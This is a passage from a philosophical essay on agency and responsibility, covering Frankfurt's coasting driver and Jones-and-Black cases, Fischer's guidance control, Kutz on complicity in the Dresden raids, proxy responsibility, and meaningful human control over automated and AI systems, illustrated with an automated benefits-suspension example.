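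Even if readiness to intervene is not sufficient for action, it might be necessary. The obvious counterexamples are acts that nobody can stop once they have begun. Frankfurt's theory concerns the movement of the arm, so a darts player's inability to recall a dart in flight is not by itself an objection to it. The harder case is the last instant before release, when it may also be too late to stop the arm. Laboratory work on cancelling movements bears on whether and when such a moment comes. If it does, Levy's condition implies that the end of the throw is not the player's action, although the beginning was.

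It seems better to judge the throw as a whole. Joseph Raz, in a passage that Owens quotes, writes that people's beliefs guide their intentional actions all the way, or at least "as far as that kind of action can be guided by its agent". Raz was describing how beliefs guide actions, not defining action by a power to intervene, but his qualification also fits the dart throw. A player who guides the throw for as long as anyone can guide a throw has guided it. There must be some minimum, however. Otherwise Carl could claim to have guided his trembling as far as trembling can be guided, even though it cannot be guided at all. The player meets the minimum because he controlled an earlier part of the same movement.

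The dart example is less of a problem for the custody claim, because the player could have stopped the throw until it was too late, and custody requires only that.

As Carter (2023) reports in *The Coast is Not Clear*, Alfred Mele attacked necessity in a different way, by making two changes to the story of the coasting driver. First, he added a mind-reading demon that would have paralysed the driver if he had decided to intervene. The driver is content and never tries to intervene. He still seems to be coasting on purpose, even though he is in no position to intervene. Frankfurt is poorly placed to resist this example, because the demon closely resembles the hidden interveners in his 1969 paper, and Di Nucci has charged that the two papers contradict each other.

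In Mele's second version there is no demon, but the driver is reckless and has resolved to coast no matter what. He is able to intervene but not at all prepared to. Carter replies that being prepared should just mean being able. If the driver, heading for a cliff, saw his family in the road, he would brake, so his resolution has not taken away his power to do so. This reply saves Frankfurt's theory, but it merges two conditions that Frankfurt stated separately, being prepared to intervene and being in a position to.

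Custody depends only on the ability to intervene. An official who has resolved to approve every file, regardless of its contents, has custody of them all by hn.cbp's definition, because she could refuse any of them. But if the purpose of custody is that somebody might stop a bad decision, her resolution defeats that purpose almost as completely as a demon that prevented her from refusing.

### From bodies to offices

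These theories concern a single person moving her own body, so they can support a claim about institutions only by analogy. The climber example gives some support to the idea that a person can contribute to a result without its being her action, because Carl's intention helped cause the fall. The example of the coasting driver supports the idea that a person can be the agent of something by watching it and leaving it alone. A caseworker who reads a file carefully and lets a justified suspension proceed might be its agent in the same way.

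Frankfurt, Steward and Levy discuss only a person's power over her own movements, such as the payments clerk's typing, so their theories do not show that an agent needs the power to stop everything she helps bring about. Steward comes closest to supplying the step that hn.cbp leaves undefended, from a lack of agency to a lack of responsibility. She holds that only agents can be morally responsible, and finds this too plausible to need an argument. But she means that a responsible being must be an agent in general, as the clerk is, not that it must have had custody of each outcome.

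Breathing is the more useful comparison for automated decisions. Suppose the agency's software suspends hundreds of claims a day and corrects its own errors, and the supervisor can cancel any suspension by pressing a button. If being able to intervene were enough for action, she would be suspending every claim, including those she has never heard of and those the software suspends while she is asleep. It is more natural to say that the process runs by itself until she attends to it.

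The comparison fails in one respect, and the difference counts against the office. A person whose automatic breathing fails feels short of breath and can take over, but when a suspension is wrong, the claimant feels it first, and the supervisor may hear nothing until the seven days have passed.

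## Responsibility without the power to stop

Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car because he could step in if he had to. Nine years before he described the driver, Frankfurt argued that a person can be fully responsible for an act even though someone else had made sure he could not avoid it. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that responsibility requires custody, because in Frankfurt's example all the custody belongs to someone other than the man who seems to be to blame.

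### Jones and Black

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* describes a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does it. Frankfurt thinks Jones's responsibility depends on why he acted. If Jones panicked, forgot his earlier decision and acted only from fear, he is not responsible. If he is so stubborn that no threat could have moved him, he is responsible, but the threat did not take away his alternatives. Frankfurt is most interested in a third case, in which Jones would have given in to the threat, as any reasonable person would, but in fact acted only on his original reasons. He holds this Jones fully responsible, and concludes that coercion excuses people because it moves them to act, not because it leaves them no alternative.

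A critic can reply that Jones had a way out, since he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. So Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act. The act can be anything, and Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* makes it the killing of a man called Smith. Black prefers not to intervene unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the killing, he will make Jones decide to kill Smith and carry it out. He can tell in advance because Jones's face has always twitched before one decision and never before the other. Jones decides for his own reasons to kill Smith and does so, and Black never intervenes.

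Frankfurt left open how Black would force the decision. He might hypnotise Jones, give him a potion that produces an irresistible compulsion, or manipulate his brain directly. Readers with their own theory of what "could have done otherwise" means may choose any method that would leave Jones unable to do otherwise in that sense. Readers who distrust stories about manipulators may replace Black with a machine or natural forces.

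Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, because Black would have made sure he did it. Yet Jones seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt concludes that the principle of alternate possibilities is false. He reasons that Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without Black, so his inability to do otherwise does not help explain why he acted and therefore cannot excuse him. Frankfurt proposes a narrower principle instead, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it "only because he could not have done otherwise".

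The spiteful caseworker in the variant of the benefits example is in much the same position as Jones, because the software would have ignored a refusal and she did not know it. The broken cancel function would be a good excuse if she had seen the error in the record and pressed cancel, and the suspension had gone through anyway. But the fault did not influence her, so she can hardly use it as an excuse.

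### Control without alternatives

If responsibility does not require alternatives, it presumably still requires control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains what kind by comparing two cars. In the first, everything works, and the driver turns right when he could have turned left. In the second, the steering has a hidden fault, so any attempt to turn elsewhere would also have sent the car to the right. The driver makes no such attempt and steers right exactly as he did in the first car. Fischer says the driver has "guidance control" of the second car, because he steers it, but lacks "regulative control", the power to steer it somewhere else. In Fischer's view, responsibility requires only guidance control. The name is confusing, because guidance control requires less than Frankfurt's guidance, which includes being in a position to intervene effectively.

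Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control, one of which is that the act must come from a process that responds to reasons. We test this by keeping the process that actually led to the act, leaving out anything that was ready to intervene but didn't, and varying the reasons. Jones killed Smith after ordinary deliberation. If he had deliberated in the same way but noticed a policeman in the doorway, he would probably have put the gun down. The process therefore responds to reasons, even though Black would never have let him put the gun down.

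Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, sets a "moderate" standard for how responsive the process must be to reasons. The person must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern, but needs only some capacity to act on them. He rejects requiring the process to follow every sufficient reason, since weak-willed people fail that test and we still blame them. But it isn't enough that some possible incentive would move the person.

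The other condition is that the process must be the agent's own. If someone secretly stimulated a person's brain in a way that tracked reasons, the resulting acts would not be hers. Fischer thinks people make their ordinary deliberation their own by taking responsibility for it, that is, by coming to see themselves as the source of what it produces. Many philosophers have resisted this part of the theory, and Fischer says he could do without it if necessary. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, argues that the two conditions are not sufficient, because an agent could satisfy both and act intentionally without guiding what she does.

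Despite these problems, the theory gives an appealing account of official decisions. A caseworker who approves every file without reading it has a working cancel button, but her approvals do not respond to anything in the files. A colleague who reads each file and decides on the merits has guidance control of her approvals even if, unknown to her, her cancel button doesn't work. Ranking them by custody puts the first caseworker above the second, which seems backwards if the question is whose decisions these are. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) take a related approach to machines and try to turn responsiveness to reasons into design requirements for vehicles that drive themselves part of the time.

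### What was still open to Jones

Many philosophers think Jones had an alternative. He could not have prevented the killing, but he could have failed to do it on his own, and Black would then have had to step in. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and considers them too slight to matter. If Black had stepped in, he would have controlled Jones, and it is hard to see how the possibility of being controlled could make Jones responsible for murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of the principle answer that the alternative need not be an action. It might be enough that Jones would have refrained from choosing as he did, if refraining counts as something a person does.

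A different reply appeals to general abilities. A driver stranded in the wilderness without a car can still drive, in the sense that she has the skill. Black leaves all of Jones's skills intact, so in this sense Jones could have decided otherwise. But this reply doesn't help a defender of custody, because custody is the power to stop a particular decision in the actual circumstances. The caseworker with the dead button lacks that power despite knowing how to click it.

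Other critics object that cases involving hidden neurosurgeons reveal little about ordinary blame, and would restrict the principle to ordinary circumstances. Fischer and Ravizza give a less exotic example, a driving school's car with dual controls. The learner, Sally, steers to the right. The instructor wants her to go right, and would have turned the wheel himself if she had started to go any other way. In an office that runs on software that completes a step whether or not anyone approves it, the circumstances of a Frankfurt case could be quite common.

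### The problem with the twitch

The most influential objection concerns the sign that Black relies on to predict Jones's decision. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something earlier has already fixed the decision, and anyone who believes that determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still decide against the killing when it is too late for Black to prevent that decision, so he has a real alternative. Either way, the story fails to show a person who is responsible but has no alternative.

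Derk Pereboom tried to answer the objection with an example about tax evasion. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal deduction, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him choose to evade if it does. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats. The device responds only to a sign that Joe might refuse, so his actual decision does not follow from any sign. But he could not have decided to pay without first triggering the device. If Joe could have brought the moral reason to mind by trying, however, he had an alternative that might matter, because we could blame him for not thinking about it.

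In *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Fischer (2012) is willing to suppose that determinism is true, and draws only the conditional conclusion that if Jones is not responsible, that is not because he lacked an alternative. It takes a separate argument to settle whether determinism excuses him in some other way. As *Responsibility and Control* (1982) pointed out, somebody could accept Frankfurt's point and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Conversely, *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends the view that people can have free will in a deterministic world, but dismisses Frankfurt's argument for it as a bad one.

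Fischer admits that every step of his argument is highly contentious. He reports that by 2012 some journals had stopped accepting papers on Frankfurt cases.

### If Black takes over

Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt refuted himself. The 1969 story works only if Jones kills Smith both when Black stays idle and when Black steps in because Jones is about to decide against killing him. But according to Frankfurt's 1978 paper, a movement is a person's action only if he guides it. Once Black controls Jones's nerves, Jones cannot correct or inhibit his movements. Black, not Jones, then kills Smith, using Jones as a policeman uses a baton.

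Frankfurt could reply that failing to kill someone differs from avoiding killing them. If the earth had exploded a moment before the shot, Jones would not have killed Smith, but he would not have avoided killing him either. Di Nucci accepts the distinction and thinks it supports his own argument. Jones was already going to do something else, so Black is not the reason he doesn't kill Smith. Black changes only whether Smith dies. This holds even if Black is watching for an involuntary twitch, because the twitch shows what Jones was about to decide.

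But perhaps Black could interfere just long enough to produce the decision, rather than take over completely, and leave Jones to plan and carry out the killing himself. Di Nucci compares this to a passenger who grabs the wheel to make the car take the right exit, then lets go so that the driver can drive on. Jones would then be acting for most of the story, and would kill Smith in both versions.

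Di Nucci answers that Jones was going to spare Smith, so once he regains control he will presumably return to that plan, and Black has to guarantee that he does not. If Black does this by correcting Jones again and again, he has taken over after all. If Black only keeps watch and never needs to correct Jones again, the situation is the same as in the original story, with Jones acting on his own while Black watches. But there are now further possibilities in which Black would have to step in, and Frankfurt's story was supposed to contain only two possibilities in total.

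This answer is not entirely convincing. People who have made up their minds usually go through with it, and it is not obvious why Jones would revert after Black has changed his mind. Suppose also that the potion gives Jones an irresistible urge to kill Smith, and he then loads the gun, follows Smith down the street and corrects his aim when Smith moves. Jones cannot give up the plan, but he can keep it on course, which is all that Frankfurt's guidance requires, so he does seem to act. Di Nucci could say that an urge caused by the potion is not Jones's own, but Frankfurt's theory does not explain ownership well enough to settle this. The charge of contradiction is strong if Black controls Jones's brain directly, but much weaker if he drugs him.

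If Di Nucci is right, or if the flicker of freedom is enough, Jones could have avoided being Smith's killer, but he still could not have saved Smith. Likewise, the caseworker in the variant could have avoided stopping the payment herself, but she could not have kept it from being stopped. Her case does not require a twitch, because the software ignores her decision instead of predicting it. These replies may rescue the principle that people are to blame only for acts they could have avoided, but they do not show that blame requires custody, which is a power over what happens.

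### Black's share in the killing

In a footnote, Di Nucci remarks that, on the guidance view, Black seems to take part even when he does nothing, because he could at any point correct or inhibit what Jones does. If so, Frankfurt was wrong to say that everything happens as it would have without Black, because two people would be guiding movements that Jones would otherwise have guided alone.

It would be strange to conclude that both men shoot Smith. By that reasoning, the driving instructor turns the car to the right whenever Sally does it well. As we saw with breathing, being able to take over a process does not make it one's own action. It is easier to accept that Black shares responsibility for the shooting. He knows what Jones is about to do, he could stop it with no danger to himself, and he lets it happen because he wants Smith dead. Most of us would blame him, even though he neither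 pulled the trigger nor caused Jones to pull it.

An unused veto helps make Black responsible, but not by itself. Holders of an unused veto are to blame when they knew, or should have known, that they ought to use it. Omitting to stop something is not enough for blame. For simplicity, Fischer uses "omit" in a wide sense, in which we all omit to stop the earth's rotation, and nobody is to blame for that. Having the power to stop something is not enough either. A head of state may knowingly let through a bill she considers unwise because she thinks parliament should decide such matters, and that is a good reason not to use her veto. If Sally steers towards a cyclist while the instructor looks on, he has no such reason to hold back, and protecting other people on the road is part of his job.

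### When a veto would have failed

Some people believe they have a veto when they do not. In an example from Fischer, John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save her, and walks on out of laziness. Unknown to him, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him before he reached her. John is to blame for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for failing to save the child, since he couldn't have. Alison McIntyre describes a forest ranger who idly lets a fire spread, not knowing that he couldn't have stopped it because his fuel has leaked away and his matches are wet. In both cases, responsibility for failing to stop something seems to require the power to stop it, as a defender of custody would expect.

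McIntyre then changes the story so that the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have prevented the ranger from deciding to use them. Now the ranger does seem responsible for the fire, although he could not have stopped it. McIntyre and Randolph Clarke conclude that the test is whether the person would have succeeded if he had decided to act. Fischer prefers to apply guidance control to omissions, holding fixed the obstacles that were actually present, such as the sharks in the water, and ignoring anything that would only have intervened later, such as the neurologist, who never did anything.

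Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that this line cannot hold. In the first case, the sharks are in a pen, and an observer would release them if John jumped in. In the second, there are no sharks, but the observer would give John an irresistible urge to walk on if he seriously considered a rescue. In the last, which is a Frankfurt case, John saves the child, and the observer would have forced him to do so if he had hesitated. No step seems to make a big enough difference to change the verdict, so if the sharks excuse John, Black should excuse Jones.

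One proposed repair is to ignore only the interventions that a rational agent would have chosen to make. The observer's intervention would then be irrelevant, but the sharks would still count. Swenson objects that an unsuspected phobia of water, which would have stopped John from going in, should matter no more than the observer does. The repair would also have an odd result in an office. The caseworker would be responsible for the stopped payment if a colleague would have overruled her refusal, but not if the software would have done so.

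*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* offers another argument against ignoring bystanders, using cases where the intervener stands ready to help. Suppose a supervisor cannot operate the agency's software, but a technician will cancel any suspension as soon as she asks. She surely has the power to cancel, even if she never asks. If a person on standby can give someone a power, it is hard to see why such a person could not also take one away.

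There may still be a reason to treat Jones and John differently. Jones caused Smith's death, and that connects him to it whatever else was true. John did nothing to the child, so he is connected to her death only if he could have prevented it. This explanation also clears McIntyre's second ranger of responsibility for the fire, leaving him to blame only for deciding to let it burn. But that seems easier to accept than excusing Jones for murdering Smith.

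### People who can do no other

When Charles V ordered Martin Luther to recant, Luther is supposed to have replied, "Here I stand. I can do no other." Frankfurt later called this kind of inability volitional necessity. Nobody like Black is ready to intervene if Luther wavers. Luther's own convictions move him to refuse and also leave him no alternative, and most people admire him more for it. If someone refuses to torture a stranger for money because she finds it unthinkable, we don't think less of her for being unable to accept.

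Thomas Reid objected to this kind of praise. He wrote that to say Cato was good because he could not be otherwise is to praise Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was. A more common reply traces Luther's refusal to earlier choices that formed his conscience. But people do not always seem to need such a history before they blame someone. A caseworker who has such deep contempt for claimants that she is unable to give any of them the benefit of the doubt seems worse than a colleague who is merely careless, and few people would first ask how she came to be like that.

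Luther may have had custody after all. If he had said "I recant", he would have recanted, and only his own conscience prevented him from saying it. A defender of custody ought to count this as having the power, because otherwise conscientious officials would lose custody of the very decisions they are most certain about. But suppose a caseworker is so afraid of conflict that she can never bring herself to overrule the software. If Luther has the power because his conscience is his own, while she lacks it because her fear is something she suffers from, the custody account needs what Fischer and Ravizza already have, a theory of which motives belong to a person.

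### Ulysses at the mast

Unlike Luther, who could have stopped if he had wanted to, Ulysses wanted to stop and could not. When he heard the Sirens, he ordered his sailors to untie him, and they pulled the ropes tighter, as he had told them to beforehand. At that moment the sailors, not Ulysses, had custody of his position at the mast, yet the safe passage was his plan and his achievement. The plan worked because he could not take it back. If a decision were a person's own only while he could take it back, the plan could not have been both his own and effective.

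The case of Ulysses looks like a counterexample to the custody condition, but it does not favour Frankfurt either. In Frankfurt's example, Black has no effect on Jones, whereas the ropes did hold Ulysses. He stayed at the mast only because he could not leave, so Frankfurt's replacement principle would excuse him for staying. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that responds to reasons, and ropes do not. Every account therefore has to base his responsibility on the custody he had before he was tied. A defender of custody can do this as easily as anyone else, provided that the power to stop need not last until the point of finality.

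It is harder to say whether Ulysses' sailors should have obeyed his first order, to keep him tied to the mast, or his later one, to release him. Suppose a claimant asks a benefits agency to hold back part of each payment for her rent, and to refuse if she later asks for it early. If she does ask, the clerk has two conflicting instructions from her. Following the later one gives her back custody of the money but defeats her purpose in giving it up. There may be good reasons to follow it anyway, if her circumstances have changed in ways she did not foresee, but they concern her welfare and present wishes. They do not show that the original arrangement was any less her decision.

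### What a defender of custody can concede

A defender of custody can concede that Jones murdered Smith and that the spiteful caseworker is to blame for approving the suspension, whether or not either could have changed the result. The caseworker's approval is just as spiteful if the cancel button doesn't work, so the broken button is no reason to resent her less. She is probably also responsible for the stopped payment, if her approval actually caused it. The defender can also accept that a person may have custody before the outcome, as Ulysses did.

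Someone whose only connection to an outcome is that they did not stop it seems to be responsible for it only if they had an effective power to stop it. This is less certain when the obstacle would have affected their decision rather than its result. Supervisors and reviewers often have only this connection to a harm. They have usually caused nothing, so if their veto would not have worked, they can be blamed for not trying to use it or for not finding out that it was broken, but not for the harm itself.

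The defender can also still claim that penalties depend on whether the person could have acted otherwise. David Widerker argues that someone we blame is entitled to ask what he should have done instead, and the law likewise considers whether he had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the conduct. The caseworker in the variant should have refused to sign, even though the claimant would still have missed her rent. But if a supervisor pressed cancel in time, reported that it had no effect and had no other way to stop the payment run, nobody at the agency could say what the supervisor should have done instead.

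## Responsibility through taking part or handing over

The supervisor whose cancel button failed did nothing to bring about the suspension. A clerk in the payments office helped bring it about by entering it, though she could never have stopped it. Christopher Kutz would not readily excuse her on that ground. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people who knowingly join in a collective wrong are accountable for all of it, however little their own share mattered. Other writers extend responsibility to people who handed the job to someone else and did none of it themselves. Both approaches conflict with hn.cbp's claim that nobody is responsible for a delegated decision.

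### The Dresden raids

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. He describes the raids as inhumane and strategically worthless, and thinks those who ordered them should have seen this. About 8,000 airmen took part, and so many aircraft dropped bombs that no single crew made a noticeable difference. Each airman could truthfully tell a survivor that she would have suffered just as much without him.

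In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) sets out two principles that limit accountability. Under the individual difference principle, a person is accountable for a harm only if something he did made a difference to whether it occurred. Under the control principle, he is accountable only for events he has control over. Kutz rejects both in favour of the complicity principle, which holds that if I intentionally participate in a wrong that others do or a harm that they cause, I am accountable for what we do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

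Kutz bases this on what participants intend. If I buy wine for a picnic and you buy the cheese, I buy the wine because I intend that we have a picnic. Kutz calls this a participatory intention. I am the "exclusive author" of buying the wine, since only I can say "I did it", and an "inclusive author" of the picnic, since I am one of those who can say "We did it". Similarly, an airman who drops his bombs as his part in burning a city has made the burning his own project, and the other crews carry out his will as well as theirs. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz concludes that such an intention is enough to make each airman accountable for the whole firebombing.

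Critics object that this blames people for what they could not affect. Kutz can reply that each airman did affect whether he himself took part. The complicity principle applies only to people who joined in intentionally, most of whom could have stayed out. An airman who would have faced a court martial for refusing to fly is a harder case.

This reply does not answer the whole objection. Suppose fog forces commanders to call off a similar raid on another city after take-off. Its crews made the same choice as the Dresden crews but killed nobody. If blame depends on what people control, both groups deserve equal blame, and it is unclear what being accountable for the deaths adds. Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests an answer. Levine thinks the Dresden crews have a lasting moral tie to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not have. That tie calls for regret, remembrance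 and self-scrutiny, and perhaps for active support for peace with Germany after the war, none of which is a penalty. The complicity principle is much easier to accept if it determines what people must answer for and help to mend, but leaves open how harshly to judge them.

Kutz may also give up on causation too quickly. The city would have burned without any given airman, but he may still have helped to burn it. Jones caused Smith's death even though Black would have made sure of it anyway. If the crews caused the fire together, we can hold them responsible on ordinary grounds, without appealing to a shared intention. Some harms seem to require this kind of explanation. Farmers who have never met may ruin a common pasture because each grazes a few animals too many, and we may blame them even though they have no joint project.

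Kutz's complicity principle therefore matters most for participants who caused none of the harm, such as an airman whose bombs failed to release. Many people would blame him for what he tried to do rather than for the deaths. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) is more sympathetic to the principle and argues for expanding it.

### "I only work in the lab"

People in large organisations often deny that they share the organisation's goals. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a big company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. The engineer has doubts about the company's work but stays, and Kutz considers him complicit. Kutz says the same of Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on research that is funded by the US Defense Department and likely to have military uses. Miriam says that she only works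 in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not plausibly keep seeing it any other way.

Pauer-Studer replies that some people sustain such views without difficulty, because they are good at deceiving themselves. She would ask instead whether a person's account of his job is coherent, given the rules and aims that define it. A basketball player can commit fouls, but he cannot reject the rules that define the game and still be a basketball player. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge whose position depended on the organisation's principles, whatever he believed about his own work.

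By this test, the payments clerk cannot describe her work as mere typing, because the purpose of her entries is to stop people's payments. But a benefits agency differs from the SS, because there is nothing wrong with stopping payments to people who are not entitled to them. The woman in the example lost her money through an error that nobody at the agency wanted. If the clerk knows that the software regularly cuts off people who are entitled to benefits, she is in much the same position as the engineer. If she has no reason to suspect it, she has still taken part in what the agency did to the woman. She may therefore have good reason to join in an apology, but she hardly deserves blame.

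On Kutz's view, then, somebody will probably be accountable for an automated decision, because the people who run the scheme have intentions even though the software has none. There may be dozens of these people, and the greater risk is that none of them will feel accountable because so many others are too.

### Employers and proxies

Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay when its delivery driver runs into a parked car, even if it hired the driver carefully. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) explains this by distinguishing authorship from ownership. The employee is the author of the bad driving, while the employer only owns its consequences, much as a dog's owner has to pay for what the dog destroys. Making the employer pay does not imply that it did anything wrong.

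Courts usually impose employers' liability only if an employee committed a wrong in the course of the job. If the caseworker took reasonable care and the error lay in the software, there may be no wrong by an employee for which the agency is liable. The claimant would then need to show that the agency itself was careless, or rely on some other rule that entitles her to the money.

Garcia-Godinez thinks people who act through a proxy have a closer connection to the result. Suppose a landlord sells a house through an estate agent. The sale consists of two events: the landlord authorises it, and the agent carries it out. By authorising it, the landlord transfers a power he already has, so he could not authorise the sale of somebody else's house. Garcia-Godinez also denies that a person who orders a murder kills by proxy, since nobody has the power to authorise a murder. As long as the agent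 stays within the authority granted, the landlord is the author of the sale, even if he was on holiday when it happened.

Garcia-Godinez treats blame for a defect in the house separately from compensation for it. The landlord and the agent are both to blame if both knew of the defect or should have known, because the sale needed both of them. Either can escape blame by showing that his ignorance was not his fault. The landlord has to compensate the buyer if the agent kept within the authority granted. Otherwise the agent counts as the author and has to bear the cost, though the landlord may also be liable for poor supervision.

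This last rule can be hard on outsiders. Garcia-Godinez imagines a spokesperson who reveals prices without having heard that the company now forbids it. The company may then argue that it is not liable for the resulting harm, even though neither the spokesperson nor the public could have known about the new limit. The law of agency often protects outsiders in such cases by holding the company to the authority its spokesperson appeared to have.

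The landlord is responsible because he granted the power, whether or not he can withdraw it. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that handing over a decision also hands over responsibility for it. But it applies only where the delegate is another agent who accepts the role and acts on his own understanding of it, and a matching program does not accept a role. In Garcia-Godinez's example of an AI system that breaks data protection rules, the proxy is the IT company that a client hired to install the system. The software is closer to a tool, and we ordinarily attribute what is done with a tool to the person using it.

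AI agents, programs that carry out whole series of tasks for a user, are harder to classify. They can book travel or buy tickets while the user does something else. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), applies theories of organisation to them and argues that delegation redistributes responsibility without removing it. Mateescu considers such delegation legitimate only if the user has authorised the particular activities, which takes more than accepting a product's general terms. The system must also work within clear limits, and the user must be able to find out what it did and why, interrupt or contest it, revoke its authority at any time, and keep the skills needed to supervise it.

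Delegation in hn.cbp's sense, which leaves nobody able to stop the system, fails this test by definition. But someone still made the illegitimate handover. A director who gives up every means of stopping a system has taken a risk with other people's income, and we can blame her for that. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026) also says that people who delegate to AI agents remain accountable. It recommends spending limits, review before changes take effect, and actions that are easy to reverse, because such agents can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one and can produce convincing but subtly wrong results. Most of these precautions keep custody. But here custody is a duty that a responsible person owes to others, and she is still responsible if she fails in it.

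### Handing over a task to control its result

People usually adopt a technology to gain more control over some task, and then worry that it will take control away from them. Di Nucci (2020) named his book *The Control Paradox* after this pattern. In the DataEthics interview *Bioethics Professor*, he gives the example of Watson, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Doctors hoped for more precise diagnoses but feared that Watson would end up deciding who lived and who died.

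The paradox is less puzzling if we separate control over a result from control over each step towards it. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, had already argued that the lack of direct and conscious control is not in itself a reason to fear a machine. Suppose the director of the benefits agency wants every entitled claimant to receive the right amount. Her caseworkers get one claim in twenty wrong, while a new program gets one in a hundred wrong. If she hands the claims to the program, she and her staff will take part in far fewer decisions, but she will gain control in the sense that she will get the result she wants more often.

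It might be better to say that the director has gained reliability rather than control. Someone who moves to a sunny country gets the weather she wants more often, but she does not control it. The director controls the results only if they would change when she had good reason to want different ones, for example because parliament had widened the entitlement. Her gain is also across claims in general, and a claimant whose case is the one in a hundred that goes wrong may be worse off than before if the caseworker who would have noticed the mistake has gone.

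Di Nucci accepts that a machine may advise, but he thinks a doctor should evaluate the advice and the patient should share in the decision. He also holds that people must be able to explain every step of an algorithm. This is very strict, since few doctors could explain every step of a colleague's judgment. He worries that poor countries may buy expensive software and close training programmes for young doctors, leaving nobody able to judge its advice. hn.cbp similarly fears that people will lose the ability to take a task back.

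According to Di Nucci, we can delegate some control but should not delegate responsibility, because machines are not responsible. This is sound advice, but it does not show that some person is always to blame when a machine goes wrong. A mountain cannot be responsible for a landslide, and no person is to blame for it either. To show that a person is responsible for what a machine did, we still need to connect her with it.

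### Meaningful human control

The most developed account of this connection is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners and diplomats worried about autonomous weapons had agreed on the slogan that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had explained in detail what that required. The paper bases its explanation on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. It treats a machine as part of the process through which people act, and proposes two conditions that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

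The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the outcome. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the idea with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The agency's matching rule has the same fault, because it responds to the job record rather than to whether the claimant still has the job.

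Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The name is a little misleading because tracing usually looks back to an earlier act, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to make sure in advance that at least one of these people is fit to answer for the system's effects and therefore has a motive to prevent harm.

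Neither condition requires anyone to stay at the controls. Military planners might keep a weapon under control by choosing carefully where and when to use it, even if nobody is watching when it strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt, however, that commanders currently know enough about such weapons to do this. Being at the controls isn't sufficient either, as Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) show in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* with a convoy of partly automated trucks. Each truck follows about 0.3 seconds behind the one ahead, which is roughly a person's reaction time. The drivers behind the leader can see little except the back of another truck, and may need more than thirty seconds to get ready to take over. They could grab the wheel at any moment, but in an emergency it would probably do no good. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025)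 makes the same point about people who supervise systems that work much faster than they can.

Custody and meaningful human control can therefore exist without each other. The benefits agency has custody of the suspension, because three officials can cancel it, but its software fails the tracking condition. A different program could contact the former employer before suspending anyone's benefits and drop the matter if the job had ended. If an engineer understood how it worked and accepted that she would have to answer for it, this program might satisfy both conditions, but nobody would have custody if nobody could cancel its decisions. Most claimants would be better off with this second program, at least until it met a situation the engineer had not thought of, when they would want somebody to be able to cancel its decision.

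This kind of control does not guarantee good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what he wants, even though his reasons are bad, and he is plainly to blame for the result. An agency that deliberately used a crude matching rule to save money would be in the same position, and its staff could not excuse themselves by saying that the software had made the decision.

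Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no individual meets the conditions of responsibility. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. This is as close as they come to hn.cbp's view, but the gap arises because knowledge is divided, and it would remain even if every commander had a working off switch. The gap may also be smaller than they suggest. The programmers could have warned the commanders, and somebody sent the commanders into the field without proper training. We can blame these people for their earlier failures, even if none of them satisfies the tracing condition when the weapon fires.

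### Where tracing fails

Blaming people for what they failed to do earlier is tracing in its usual sense, as with John and the unread treadmill booklet. Van den Hoven applies this to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Pilots normally defer to the system in an emergency, though they can override it. Before flying, the pilot should make sure the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later finds himself locked into a course he should not take, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But he also has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them was careless and he was not, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

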